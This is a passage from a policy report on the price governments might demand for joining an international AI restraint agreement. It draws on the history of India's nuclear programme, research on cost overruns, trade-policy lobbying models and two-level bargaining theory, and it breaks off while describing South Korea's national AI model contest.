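Bhabha's estimate of 18 months is harder to judge. He was counting from a political decision, and no prime minister took that decision in 1964, so the ten years to the actual test do not prove him wrong. The supply of plutonium is a better check. The new separation plant at Trombay, near Bombay, ran badly for years, and Nuclear Weapon Archive estimates that India did not have enough plutonium for a single device until about 1969. A crash programme might have fixed the plant sooner. American intelligence, which had no institutional stake in the programme, made a similar estimate in October 1964, judging that India could build a weapon within one to three years.

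His private figures were less extreme than his public ones. In January 1965 he told a visiting American scientist that making and testing one crude device would cost about $10 million. The following year a British government panel thought a single test would cost only about $2.8 million, given the plants India already had. One explosion was cheap, but it was misleading to suggest that an arsenal would be cheap too.

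### Shastri's compromise and Sarabhai's halt

On 27 November 1964, Shastri's government defeated a motion in parliament to build nuclear weapons. But as a concession, Shastri agreed to a secret project that would allow India to set off a "peaceful nuclear explosion", for uses such as mining, within six months of a final decision. Such a device relies on the same physics as a bomb. The Central Intelligence Agency thought the arrangement let both sides claim success, since opponents of the bomb could say that India's policy had not changed, and supporters could feel that they were not losing a year.

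Bhabha's low estimate helped him win a smaller project, in which a team of scientists would prepare for an explosion, but not a weapons programme. He kept looking for shortcuts. In February 1965, according to the Nuclear Museum, he told the American diplomat George Ball that India could produce a device in 18 months, or in six with an American blueprint. He had first given the 18-month estimate four months earlier.

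Shastri and Bhabha both died in January 1966. The new prime minister, Indira Gandhi, chose Vikram Sarabhai, a physicist who also led India's space research, to run the Atomic Energy Commission. In June, Sarabhai ordered a halt to the explosives project and confiscated its papers, perhaps without consulting Gandhi. He said a bomb without a whole defence system around it was a "paper tiger". Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, remembered him attacking Bhabha's cost estimate by saying that anyone could quote the price of two yards of cloth, but "two yards cannot be produced unless you ...".

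China tested another bomb in May 1966, so the outside threat remained, but Sarabhai had replaced Bhabha as the person who told the prime minister how much a bomb would cost. Ji (2021) argues in *Unfriendly guardians* that India's ambiguous nuclear policy came from tensions inside its institutions rather than fear of an external threat. Gandhi's secretariat had favoured Sarabhai from the start, and its rulings on who controlled what protected him from some of his critics. Bhabha had enjoyed similar authority, which shows how much a government with only one source of expert advice can depend on one appointment.

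Sarabhai's estimate may have been nearer the truth than Bhabha's, but he was not a neutral judge either. The space and nuclear programmes shared a budget, so money for explosives could have come out of money for rockets. He also worried that foreign partners would stop helping with space technology if they suspected India of building a bomb.

By late 1967 scientists at Trombay had resumed work on explosives, despite Sarabhai's earlier halt. In 1968 Sarabhai approved a small research reactor that could teach them about both power generation and the behaviour of a bomb's plutonium core. The explosives group paid for it informally and kept it out of the department's formal budget, so the Planning Commission, which oversaw public spending, did not see it. Hidden spending of this kind makes a programme's cost, already difficult to estimate, even harder to estimate.

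### The small circle of 1974

After Sarabhai died in December 1971, the scientists who wanted a test lobbied Gandhi again. They allied with defence laboratories, whose help they needed to make the explosive charges that squeeze the plutonium. Gandhi probably approved the preparations in the autumn of 1972, though no written record of this has been found. At the decisive secret meetings in early 1974, she asked no questions and gave no reasons.

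Indira Gandhi decided to carry out India's 1974 nuclear test with a few personal advisers and nuclear scientists. Nobody asked the armed forces how a bomb would affect their plans. The defence minister heard about the test ten days beforehand, and the foreign minister had 48 hours' notice. India had not prepared for Canada to cut off nuclear assistance, which it did at once. It also had no plan for a series of further tests or for building weapons. Sagan infers that security arguments were secondary, or at least that nobody examined them thoroughly.

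India's 1974 nuclear test was popular. Polls that June found that 91 percent of literate adults knew about it, and that 90 percent of those were personally proud of it. Support for Indira Gandhi rose by a third in a month. She had been at her least popular the previous winter, during a recession, riots and a split in her party. The polling institute attributed part of the rise to her crackdown on a railway strike at the same time. A rise in support after the test is also only indirect evidence of why she ordered it. She later denied a domestic motive, but conceded that the test would have been useful for elections.

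### How well India fits the model

Sagan and Itty Abraham both broadly support a domestic explanation of India's nuclear programme, but with different emphases. Drawing on Abraham's work, Sagan attributes the 1974 test to failures in the civilian nuclear industry, which had run over budget and had safety problems, so it allied itself with supporters of the bomb to justify its funding. Abraham's book, *The Making of the Indian Atomic Bomb* (1998), also puts great weight on what atomic science meant to a newly independent country that wanted to be modern, which is closer to Sagan's norms model.

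Perkovich is more cautious. In a passage quoted in South Asian Voices' *Quote of the Week: Illusions of the Nuclear Age*, he concludes that domestic factors, including individual personalities, were "at least as important" as the security environment, so China and Pakistan may still have mattered a great deal.

Wilson Center's *Hawks and Doves* describes declassified Indian letters in which Bhabha was cautious before the Chinese test. In 1960 he advised Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru to use India's plutonium only for peaceful purposes, and he thought that a few Chinese bombs would make little military difference. Nuclear Weapon Archive, however, reports that after India lost a border war with China in 1962, he privately asked Nehru to approve a test near the Chinese border. Bhabha may have been more cautious in writing than in conversation. The letters at least count against the idea that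 he simply wanted a bomb all along and waited for an excuse.

One of the earliest written arguments for an Indian nuclear weapon came from K. R. Narayanan, a China specialist in the foreign ministry. He argued in November 1964 that the Chinese test had upset the balance of power in Asia and that India would have to respond in kind. Neither he nor the armed forces fit the usual coalition of scientists and officers. Narayanan had no reactor or laboratory to defend, and the armed forces were more interested in conventional arms, though they might have gained a new weapon.

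The dates also fit poorly with Sagan's explanation. If Gandhi approved the preparations in 1972, she did so soon after a landslide election victory and a successful war against Pakistan, when she hardly needed a boost in the polls. Her troubles in 1974 could explain why she went ahead with the test that May, but not why a device was ready.

The scientists most clearly influenced the project's survival and the choice of who took part in the final decision. The evidence that they created India's wish for a nuclear option is weaker, because China's bomb gave people outside the laboratories their own reasons to want one. A restraint agreement for AI could face the same mix of real fears, in this case about dependence on a rival, and experts whose estimates determine how little the remedy appears to cost.

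### Deception, optimism and selection

The political scientist Peter Lavoy gives experts a larger role. He faults explanations based on international competition and those based on national culture for focusing too much on what limits leaders' choices. In his account, well-placed individuals spread what he calls nuclear myths, which are beliefs that nobody can verify in advance. They tell leaders that the country is insecure or lacks standing, that the bomb would fix this, and that it is affordable and within reach. A government becomes likely to build the bomb when these people convince its senior members. Bhabha made most of these claims in his radio talk, where he described the bomb as both a deterrent against a stronger state and a bargain.

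A myth in this sense can be true, and the person spreading it may believe it. It can also be about what happens to a country that goes without the technology. India's World, a foreign-affairs magazine, summarises research by Joshi and Mukherjee on the "cost of restraint", the losses a state expects if it does not answer a rival's bomb with its own. They think these losses and the cost of the bomb determine whether the state builds one. An AI expert who exaggerates the harm of falling behind therefore raises the reservation price, just as one who exaggerates the profits does.

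Evidence from many projects is useful because it is hard to show what any single expert believed. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nearly nine in ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 28 percent overall, 45 percent for rail and 20 percent for roads. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years. The researchers argued that honest mistakes should include overestimates as well as underestimates, and should shrink as planners learn. They concluded that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, or lying, by people who wanted their projects built.

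Other researchers have offered less damning explanations. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already described the planning fallacy, in which people predict from the details of their own plan and ignore how similar plans turned out. Their forecasts are sincere but tend to be too optimistic. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) objected that much of an apparent overrun depends on which early estimate is used as the baseline, and that projects often grow after approval because clients ask for more.

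Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau (2013) showed that cost overruns can occur even when forecasts are unbiased. Suppose ten teams honestly estimate the costs of ten similar projects, some too high and some too low. A ministry that funds the projects with the lowest estimates will mostly pick those whose teams guessed too low, and these will run over budget. National AI programmes could easily have the same problem, because a government that chooses the proposal promising the most for the least money is likely to pick one with optimistic estimates, even if every proposal is honest.

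Flyvbjerg later gave optimism more weight alongside deception, and suggested that deception matters more where political pressure is strong. Optimism and deception both raise the reservation price, but they call for different remedies, because penalties may deter lying but will do little to correct sincere mistakes.

Information technology is closer to AI than roads are, and its record is worse. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) gives an average cost overrun of 73 percent for IT projects. For the 18 percent of projects with the largest overruns, the average was 447 percent.

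### What sovereign AI would cost

The best-known European figure comes from *EuroStack*, a February 2025 report by Francesca Bria, Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone. It calls for about €300 billion over ten years to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology in every layer, from raw materials and chips to cloud services, software and AI. Its publisher, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, is a German foundation tied to the media group Bertelsmann and does not sell chips or cloud services. But a month later, around a hundred European companies and associations, including Airbus and the cloud provider OVHcloud, signed a letter backing the same idea and calling for public bodies to buy European.

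Chamber of Progress, an American trade association whose backers have included Amazon, Apple and Google, put the cost of EuroStack at more than €5 trillion, almost seventeen times the lower estimate of €300 billion. The association's backers would lose sales if Europe replaced their products, so they have as much reason to want a high figure as European suppliers have to want a low one. The two estimates also largely cover different things. The higher one is closer to the cost of replacing everything American firms supply, while the lower one is for an investment programme that would leave Europe buying a good deal from abroad. A minister who heard only the lower figure might wrongly assume that the programme would make Europe independent of foreign suppliers.

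A "CERN for AI" would be narrower. It is named after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, which many governments fund together. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a joint laboratory for trustworthy AI that would cost roughly €30–35 billion over its first three years, with computing as the largest expense. The think tank would not run the laboratory. CAIRNE, a network of European AI research groups formerly called CLAIRE, has campaigned for a CERN for AI for longer, and such a laboratory might employ its members.

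A three-year budget leaves out the fourth year, when the chips would be ageing and competitors would have newer ones. It also assumes that Europe could recruit enough of the best researchers, who have well-paid alternatives. Neither this figure nor EuroStack's includes an allowance for failure. If both exceeded their budgets by the average for IT projects, EuroStack would cost about €520 billion and the laboratory €52–61 billion. These are rough illustrations, since neither proposal is an ordinary IT project, but they show how much a typical overrun could add to a headline figure.

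Benefits are harder to price than costs. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, offer a formal model of how a government should divide its money. They work for Accenture, a consulting firm with government clients, though they wrote in a personal capacity. In simplified form, the government tries to maximise

*W* = *αS* + (1 − *α*)*G* − *λP*

where *S* is an index of national control over data, computing, models and norms, running from 0 to 1. *G* is the gain from openness to other countries, *P* is the exposure that openness brings, and *λ* is how much the government worries about that exposure. The weight *α* is how much it cares about sovereignty compared with openness.

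An extra rupee of spending is worth *α* times the amount it adds to *S*. If an adviser persuades the minister to raise *α* from 0.4 to 0.8, each extra rupee appears twice as valuable, although it buys the same computers. The weight on openness, 1 − *α*, falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Nobody can check *α* against purchase records, because it expresses what the government wants.

Singh and Sengupta acknowledge this and recommend interdependence over isolation. But when they apply the model to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, they infer a high weight on sovereignty from the large sums those governments spend on it. That inference is sound if the spending reflects what the country wants. If a programme coalition obtained the money, the weight would reflect the coalition's preferences rather than the nation's, and using it in the model would make the spending appear justified.

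The model is more helpful on costs that a simple budget might miss. In it, spending on AI models achieves much less if either data or computing lags behind. Singh and Sengupta also warn that India, whose national AI programme has a budget of about $1.14 billion, lacks a coordinated plan for updating, monitoring and correcting its models after training. A cost estimate that stopped at the end of training would omit this later work.

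Governments seem to have moved towards claiming benefits that are harder to check. Sarkar (2026), in *Searching for European Alternatives*, collected 22 cases from 2005 to 2025 in which European public bodies decided to leave dominant software products or formats, or announced plans to. In the 15 cases before 2020, public bodies gave cost as a reason in ten and digital sovereignty in one (Barcelona, 2016). In the seven cases from 2020 onwards, they gave sovereignty in six and cost in three. Sarkar chose the cases for variety, so they are not a representative sample. An auditor can find out after a few years whether a city saved money on its word processors, but whether it became more sovereign depends largely on how sovereignty is defined, and the supplier of the new software has an interest in that definition.

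### Checking the experts

Governments can correct optimistic estimates by ignoring the details of the plan and looking at how similar projects turned out. The British Treasury has done this since 2003. Its guidance tells officials to add between 10 and 200 percent to the initial cost estimate for projects that develop new equipment, and between 10 and 54 percent to the time, until they have evidence for a smaller correction. A $10 billion programme would then be expected to cost $11–30 billion. The method needs no AI expertise, so the government doesn't have to rely on insiders. But it corrects only two of the four errors. There are too few frontier AI programmes to show how often they succeed, and supporters can always say that this one is different.

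A government can also employ its own estimators. Since 2009 the Pentagon has had an independent cost office that can make its own estimates for major weapons. Even so, by July 2024 the expected cost of the Sentinel nuclear missile had risen by 81 percent, to about $141 billion, and the Pentagon decided to continue the programme. An unbiased estimate is of limited use if the officials who receive it have already decided what to do.

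Sagan suggested that foreign governments could give a programme's domestic opponents better information about its costs. American scientists tried something like this in Delhi in June 1966, when they told Indian officials how much India would have to spend on aircraft, missiles, early warning and command systems before a bomb could deter China. Sarabhai had already made much the same point at the start of the month, and at the meeting he wanted to know what the great powers would do for India's security. Another weakness of foreign estimates is that they come from governments with a stake in restraint. The sponsors of an AI agreement would gain if a country thought its programme worthless, and the programme's scientists would be quick to point this out.

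Rival experts inside the country may have more influence. In 1970 India's atomic energy department proposed a nuclear-powered complex of farms and industry. The Planning Commission found that the department had counted the indirect benefits of using the electricity but had not worked out the cost of generating it. The commission remarked that this method would perhaps make every state electricity board in India look viable. It preferred coal and hydroelectric power.

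The commission could do this because it did not need the project to go ahead. Two AI laboratories competing for the same grant would expose each other's technical mistakes, but both would want the grant to be offered. A finance ministry has the right incentives but often lacks the technical knowledge. It could hire people from the laboratories for a few years, though some of them would expect to go back.

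If a government pays on results, as South Korea has partly done by setting its developers a performance target, insiders bear some of the loss when their forecasts are too optimistic. A company that doubts it can deliver in the 18 months it promised will be reluctant to sign a contract that pays nothing if it finishes in month 19. Small companies may not be able to afford such a contract even when their promises are sound, which would leave only large companies to take it. And a government can pay only for results it can observe. It can test whether a model answers questions well in the country's own language, but not whether the model would protect the country if a foreign supplier cut off access, unless that happens.

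## How private gains raise a government's price for restraint

Even a government with accurate estimates may demand more in return for restraint than its AI programme is worth to the country. Ministers may value a dollar for a laboratory or a national champion more than a dollar for taxpayers, because the laboratory or company can repay them with donations, jobs in politically important constituencies or public praise.

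A simple model can separate the effect of this favouritism from that of bad information. The model is an illustration original to this report, and its figures, in billions of dollars, are invented.

- *V* is the programme's true value to the country, after costs.
- *V̂* is the value the government believes, which may be higher because interested experts supplied the estimates.
- *R* is what insiders gain from the programme.
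- *λ* (lambda) is the extra weight the government gives insiders. At 0 it treats everyone equally, and at 1.5 it counts a dollar for an insider as $2.50.
- *B* is the value of the benefit package to the country.
- *s* is the *insider share*, the fraction of the package that goes to insiders.

A government that keeps its programme expects *V̂* for the country, which already includes the insiders' gains, and adds *λR* because it favours them. A government that signs gets *B* and adds *λsB*. It accepts restraint if

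*B*(1 + *λs*) ≥ *V̂* + *λR*

so its reservation price is

(*V̂* + *λR*) / (1 + *λs*).

### A worked example

Suppose the programme is worth 10 but the government believes it is worth 13, insiders gain 4 from it, and *λ* is 1.5. The government then values keeping the programme at 13 + 1.5 × 4 = 19. How much other states must offer depends on who receives the money.

| Insider share | Price if the government knew the true value | Price given what it believes |
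|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 19 |
| 50% | 9.1 | 10.9 |
| 100% | 6.4 | 7.6 |

If none of the package goes to insiders, the government's price for restraint is 19. The programme's true value accounts for 10 of this, misinformation for 3 and political weight for 6. An honest estimate of the programme's value would lower the price only to 16, because the political weight would remain.

If half the package goes to insiders, the price drops to about 10.9, because the government counts each dollar they receive as $2.50. A government that treated everyone equally would ask for 13 whatever the insider share, so the extra weight on insiders now helps the agreement. A government that favours insiders asks for more than an impartial one if their share of the package is below *R*/*V̂*, and for less if it is above. That threshold, about 31 percent here, is the insiders' share of what the government thinks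 the programme is worth.

If insiders receive the whole payment, the government will accept 7.6 for giving up a programme worth 10 to the country. Insiders gain 3.6 and everyone else loses 6. The government is just willing to sign because it counts the insiders' gain as 9 and expects everyone else to lose 9. Paying insiders can therefore buy restraint on terms that are bad for their country. With these figures, the price falls below the programme's true value once insiders receive more than 60 percent of the payment.

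Any safety from the agreement would improve the bargain. If it were worth 4 to the country, the price of a package that went entirely to insiders would fall to 6, and the country as a whole would break even. People outside the programme would still lose, because they would give up 6 for safety worth at most 4.

The states making the offer have reason to prefer a package like this because it costs them least. But it would look a lot like a bribe, and a later government might not feel bound by it. In the model, a dollar from the package is also worth as much to insiders as a dollar from the programme. A scientist who wants to build frontier AI may prefer the dollar from the programme, which would make targeting less effective than the table implies.

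### Why a government would favour insiders

The best-known formal explanation comes from trade policy. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, modelled industries that bid for protection from imports by offering politicians contributions. The politicians care about the contributions and about the welfare of voters. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2009), in *What Governments Maximize and Why*, write the government's goal as

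*G* = *aW* + *C*

where *W* is public welfare, *C* is total contributions, and *a* is how much the government values a dollar of welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. If *a* is 10, an industry has to pay ten times the damage that its tariff does to the country. Contributions can include anything that politicians value for selfish reasons, such as campaign money or personal gain.

The same reasoning gives *λ* for an AI programme. Insiders would lose *R* if the programme ended and would receive *sB* from the package, so they would pay up to *R* − *sB* to keep the programme. The government signs if the package is worth at least as much to it as the programme plus that payment:

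*aB* ≥ *aV̂* + *R* − *sB*

Moving *sB* to the left and dividing by *a* gives

*B*(1 + *s*/*a*) ≥ *V̂* + *R*/*a*

This is the earlier condition with *λ* = 1/*a*. A government that values welfare ten times as much as contributions therefore has a *λ* of 0.1. If the package gives insiders more than the programme does, *R* − *sB* is negative, and they would pay the government to sign.

### Estimates from trade policy

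Tariffs and other import barriers are evidence of the size of *a*, because a government that protects an industry at a high cost to everyone else must value that industry's support. Goldberg and Maggi (1999) applied the model to American import barriers other than tariffs in 1983. They estimated a weight of about 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions, so *λ* was about 0.02. The estimate of *λ* is low mainly because American barriers were low, and the model can explain low barriers only if the government cares a great deal about welfare.

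Gawande and his co-authors estimated 1/*a* for 54 countries, using tariffs from 1988 to 2000. They got 0.04 for the United States, 0.06 for South Korea, 0.08 for Britain, 0.37 for India and 1.47 for Bolivia. Poorer countries generally had higher values, and the ranking roughly matched a ranking by perceived corruption. But some results are odd. China's value of 0.12 was half Norway's and about a third of the Netherlands', which suggests that tariffs miss much of what a government can do for favoured firms. *India's Trade Policy for Sale*, by Cadot, Grether and Olarreaga, used another method and found that India's government weighted welfare at 5, which makes *λ* about 0.2.

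*Why is Trade Not Free?* (Adão, Becko and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure without assuming any particular kind of lobbying. It models how imports of thousands of products affect earnings in each American industry and state, then works out whose earnings the 2017 tariffs favoured. A dollar for a worker in clothing, vehicles or metals counted as much as $2.38 for a randomly chosen American, so *λ* for those industries was about 1.4.

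The next table puts some of these values into the worked example and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Source of *λ* | *λ* | Price if insiders get nothing | Price if insiders get everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg and Maggi, United States | 0.02 | 13.1 | 12.8 |
| Gawande and colleagues, Britain | 0.08 | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| Gawande and colleagues, India | 0.37 | 14.5 | 10.6 |
| Adão and colleagues, favoured American industries | 1.4 | 18.6 | 7.8 |

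If the British figure applied to AI, political weight would add only about 0.3 to the price, while misinformation would add 3. Giving the whole package to insiders would save the other states 1, so they would do better to help the government get an honest estimate. With the figure for favoured American industries, political weight would add 5.6, and the choice of recipient would matter more than anything else in the model. The 1.5 in the worked example is therefore plausible for an industry that a government especially favours, but much too high for an ordinary lobby in a rich country.

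The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The original lobbying model gives every organised industry the same weight. Adão and colleagues let the weights vary by industry, and their $2.38 is an average for the top three. Clothing is far ahead of the other two, and vehicles or metals alone would give a *λ* of about 1. The figure also depends heavily on method. According to BFI's *Why is Trade Not Free?* (2023), a University of Chicago summary of an earlier version of their paper, the top three industries counted for 450 percent more than the average, compared with 138 percent more in the later version. The earlier top three included textiles instead of vehicles.

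The low estimates are also doubtful. Goldberg and Maggi's results imply that lobbies represented more than 80 percent of Americans, which is hard to believe, although the margin of error is wide. *A Quantile-Based Test of Protection for Sale Model*, by Imai, Katayama and Krishna, tested one of the lobbying model's predictions without having to decide which industries were organised, and found no evidence for the model.

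Industries also seem to pay less for influence than they would if *λ* were low. The industries that lobbied most gained almost $5,000 per worker a year from American tariffs, according to BFI, and spent less than $100 per worker on lobbying. A government that valued welfare fifty times as much as contributions would accept $100 only for a tariff that cost the country $2 or less. Lobbying budgets leave out campaign donations, but these would have to be enormous to make up the difference.

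Applying any of these numbers to AI is an inference. Tariffs often protect industries with many workers, who vote, whereas an AI laboratory may employ only a few hundred people. But Adão and colleagues found that lobbying explained only about a fifth of the variation in how much the government favoured different workers. A government might likewise favour an AI company that had never given it anything, perhaps because ministers like to be seen with its founders.

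### When insiders can block the agreement

Insiders in the lobbying model can only bid for a politician's support. Song (2008), in a third paper titled *Protection for Sale*, objected that the model leaves out the legislature, which in the United States has to ratify the trade policy the executive proposes. If the insiders' allies control enough votes there, they can block an agreement the government wants.

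Insiders with a veto will accept a package only if *sB* ≥ *R*, so it must be worth at least *R*/*s* as well as meeting the government's price. In the worked example, an insider share of 20 percent gives a government price of 14.6, but the insiders would block anything below 20. At 10 percent, they would block anything below 40. If their share is zero, no package is large enough. The veto has no effect once their share reaches 31 percent, because any package that satisfies the government then gives them at least the 4 they would lose.

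That assumes the insiders act as one group and ask only to be no worse off. If a laboratory and a ministry each have a veto, each needs its own compensation, and overpaying one won't satisfy the other. A group that knows its consent is essential may also hold out for more than it would lose.

The political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiations as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). A national leader sits at two tables, facing foreign leaders at one and domestic parties, ministries and interest groups at the other. Negotiators first reach a tentative deal, and then each country decides whether to ratify it. A country's win-set is the set of deals that would get enough support at home. The two sides can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

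Domestic groups cannot change the deal without reopening the talks, so they have to compare it with having no deal. Putnam argues that the less a group would suffer without a deal, the fewer deals it will accept. An AI laboratory would suffer very little, since it would carry on with its programme.

Ratification need not involve a vote. If a government agrees to an austerity plan with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the country's unions refuse to cooperate, Putnam counts that as a failure to ratify. Japan's armed forces had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. An AI agreement might need engineers to show inspectors what a cluster of chips was doing, which would give the engineers some power to obstruct the agreement even if parliament had approved it.

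In Putnam's account, a concession from other states is worth as much as it adds to the chance of ratification, whatever its total value to the country receiving it. Jimmy Carter's White House, for example, offered wavering senators public works and other inducements to get the Panama Canal treaty ratified. By contrast, a payment to BT, which could go on hosting foreign models under a restraint agreement, would do little to help if a model developer's allies held the deciding votes.

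Targeted concessions can still fail when the group receiving them is divided. In 1977 the IMF consulted Italy's unions and left-wing parties, and reshaped its proposal around long-term investment and recovery while keeping its short-term demands. The Communists supported the new version at first, but their support collapsed when the party's moderates and hardliners quarrelled.

Disagreement at home can also make a deal easier. Suppose 45 percent of a parliament would accept restraint in return for a place in a joint laboratory but not for cheap access to foreign models. Another 45 percent would accept the cheap access but not the laboratory place, and 10 percent would take either. Each package would then win with 55 percent. If 90 percent insisted on the laboratory, only that package could pass. (The proportions are Putnam's, but the AI packages are not.)

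A foreign offer can also help people who already want the policy it would require. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to a fiscal stimulus, and Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government had already wanted the policy that foreign governments were demanding, but could not get it adopted alone. In AI, that minority might be a finance ministry that thinks the national programme wastes money.

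### Internal side payments

A government can also compensate insiders itself. Mayer (1992), in *Managing domestic differences in international negotiations*, analysed such *internal side payments*, which are meant to end a domestic group's opposition to an international agreement. He cites a European concession on prunes in the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s. An official visited the French growers and arranged changes to European payments that would offset what they stood to lose to American competition.

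Suppose the government in the worked example receives a cash package and pays insiders exactly the 4 they would lose. The insiders have no reason to use their veto, and *λR* cancels out of the government's comparison because it appears on both sides. The price is then 13, the same as for a government that treats everyone equally. The 3 from misinformation remains, because compensation does not correct the estimate.

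Mayer warns that a divided country does not behave exactly like a united one even when its factions can pay each other freely, because internal bargaining can change how the factions act. Paying an AI company to stop work would also be harder for a minister to defend in public than giving it a grant, which can be presented as an investment in the country's future. The company might not want cash either. Grossman and Helpman showed that lobbies sometimes prefer protection from imports to more efficient ways of transferring money to them.

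Mayer also points out that an acceptable agreement has to be better than no agreement for the factions that can block it, but not necessarily for the nation. The package that costs 7.6 in the worked example is such an agreement.

### Opposition at home as a bargaining advantage

Domestic opposition can help a government in negotiations. In a 1960 passage that Putnam quotes, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that a negotiator's power "often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions". Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture. A leader whose parliament will reject a bad deal can refuse it more convincingly than a leader who is free to accept it.

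Suppose a leader would accept 13 in cash for restraint, and the sponsors of the agreement would pay up to 20. If they split the difference, the leader gets 16.5. If parliament will reject anything below 19, the sponsors would still rather pay 19 than have no agreement, so the leader gets 2.5 more. A parliament that insisted on 15 would not change the payment, since the leader would get more than that anyway. One that insisted on 21 would make agreement impossible.

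The programme coalition may therefore win the country a better deal. In the example, the extra 2.5 is cash that the government could spend on schools. During the Panama Canal talks, Carter's secretary of state repeatedly told the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Putnam expected dictatorships to have less success with this tactic, because a dictator's claim to be constrained by domestic pressure is harder to believe. If he is right, Saudi Arabia would gain less than India by telling the sponsors of an AI agreement that powerful people at home opposed it.

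Later theoretical work supports Schelling's conjecture only under some conditions. Most early models put a domestic constraint on only one negotiator, but Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, put one on both. A negotiator with a tight constraint still did better if the other's constraint was loose or moderate. But when the negotiators lacked full information, the opposite of Schelling's prediction could occur.

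The political scientist Macartan Humphreys found that a government benefits from division at home on issues where the negotiators disagree and from unity where they agree. If both sides wanted safer AI and disagreed only about money, a government would do best with a parliament united on safety and divided on the price.

In experiments Mayer ran with David Lax, the internal talks were completely hidden from the other side. Mayer suspects that the divided side would have found it harder to exploit its differences if the other side could have seen them. A dispute over a national AI programme would be partly visible, since firms write open letters and trade bodies lobby in public, but outsiders would not hear the cabinet's discussions.

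### Telling a real constraint from a bluff

A leader who can get more money by claiming to face opposition has a reason to exaggerate it. Such exaggeration is hard to detect, as the Bonn summit showed. Schmidt posed as a reluctant partner to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he wanted the stimulus. Most American officials did not understand his domestic strategy. Putnam says the negotiators were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics, and quotes a study of international crises which found that governments seldom tried to assess their opponents' internal politics and did it badly when they tried.

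But if a leader exaggerates domestic opposition so much that sponsors believe parliament may reject any deal, they will doubt that the leader can deliver and will value the agreement less. A leader does best to convince them that the proposed deal will certainly pass and that a slightly worse one will not. Carter managed this before Bonn by sending a senator to see Schmidt and then explaining his political problems in person. He persuaded Schmidt that he could not lift oil price controls immediately but could do so by 1981.

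Most of the public evidence about opposition to an AI agreement would come from the programme coalition. Companies might sign an open letter against restraint whether or not they could block an agreement, and a minister who wanted a better offer could quietly encourage them to sign. A law that set minimum terms would be more convincing, but Schelling warned that such commitments may demand more than the other side can give. Putnam suggests submitting a trial agreement for ratification to prove that it would fail. That would be stronger evidence than a letter, although a leader who wanted the agreement to fail might not argue hard for it.

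Suppose the sponsors value restraint at 20 and can make only one offer, in cash. They don't know whether the leader's price is 19 or whether the leader is bluffing and would take 13. An offer of 19 succeeds either way and gains them 1. An offer of 13 gains them 7, but only if the leader is bluffing. They should offer 19 only if they are at least 86 percent sure that the constraint is real. Otherwise they will offer 13, and a leader with a real constraint will have to refuse, even though both sides would have preferred a deal at 19.

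If the sponsors valued restraint at 40, they should offer 19 as soon as they were 22 percent sure. They are easier to bluff when they are more afraid of what would happen without an agreement.

The sponsors may learn more by offering a choice between 14 in cash and 11 with half reserved for insiders. A government with the political weight in the worked example would refuse the cash, since its price is 19, but accept the smaller package, since its price for that is 10.9. A bluffing government that gives insiders no extra weight would take the cash. Either way, the sponsors would pay less than 19. To design such a choice, they would need a rough idea of *λ* and of what insiders stood to lose. If a government refused both offers, the sponsors could not tell whether it sincerely believed its programme was worth 19 or was waiting for a better offer, unless they knew what its advisers had told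 it.

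## Why the price can rise once a programme is under way

A benefit package that would persuade a government to accept restraint this year may be too small in two years. Once a programme is under way, more people earn their living from it, and ministers who stop it have to explain what the country got for its money. Events abroad can also give its supporters new arguments. There is some evidence of all three in South Korea, where the state has run a contest to build a national AI model since June 2025. Nobody has offered South Korea anything for restraint, so its reservation price can only be inferred from what its government has chosen to fund.

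### How spending changes the bargain

In the earlier worked example, the government asked for $19 billion in cash when insiders stood to gain $4 billion from the programme. If new contracts raise the insiders' gain to $6 billion without adding to the country's gain, the price rises to $22 billion.

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in a 1935 study of American tariffs that new policies create a new politics. A firm that wins a contract hires staff and signs up suppliers, and these people then have something to lose. How widely the money is spread also seems to matter. In June 1993 the American space station, which had contractors in many states, survived in the House of Representatives by one vote. Four months later Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, despite having already spent about $2 billion on it.

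Past spending can also raise the price for a government with honest advisers and no favourites. The programme in the earlier example cost $10 billion at the start and had expected benefits of $10.8 billion. A government that gave it up before paying would lose $0.8 billion. If it stopped the day after paying, it would lose $10.8 billion, less whatever it could recover. If it could sell the chips and buildings for $4 billion, the price would be $6.8 billion, more than eight times what it was the day before.

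People also stick with failing projects when they have no such reason. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) asked people to imagine that their company had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar could not detect, when a rival brought out a better one. About 85 percent would have spent the last million. When the question mentioned no earlier spending, only 17 percent would have put a million dollars into the same plane. In an experiment by Barry Staw (1976), business students divided research money between two parts of a company. Students who had picked a part that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, while those who were told that someone else had picked it gave it about $9 million. Ministers who launched an AI programme are in the same position as the students who had picked the failing part, and they also answer to voters.

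### South Korea's contest for a national model

*Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the contest's target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. The science ministry chose five teams, lent them advanced chips and planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained.

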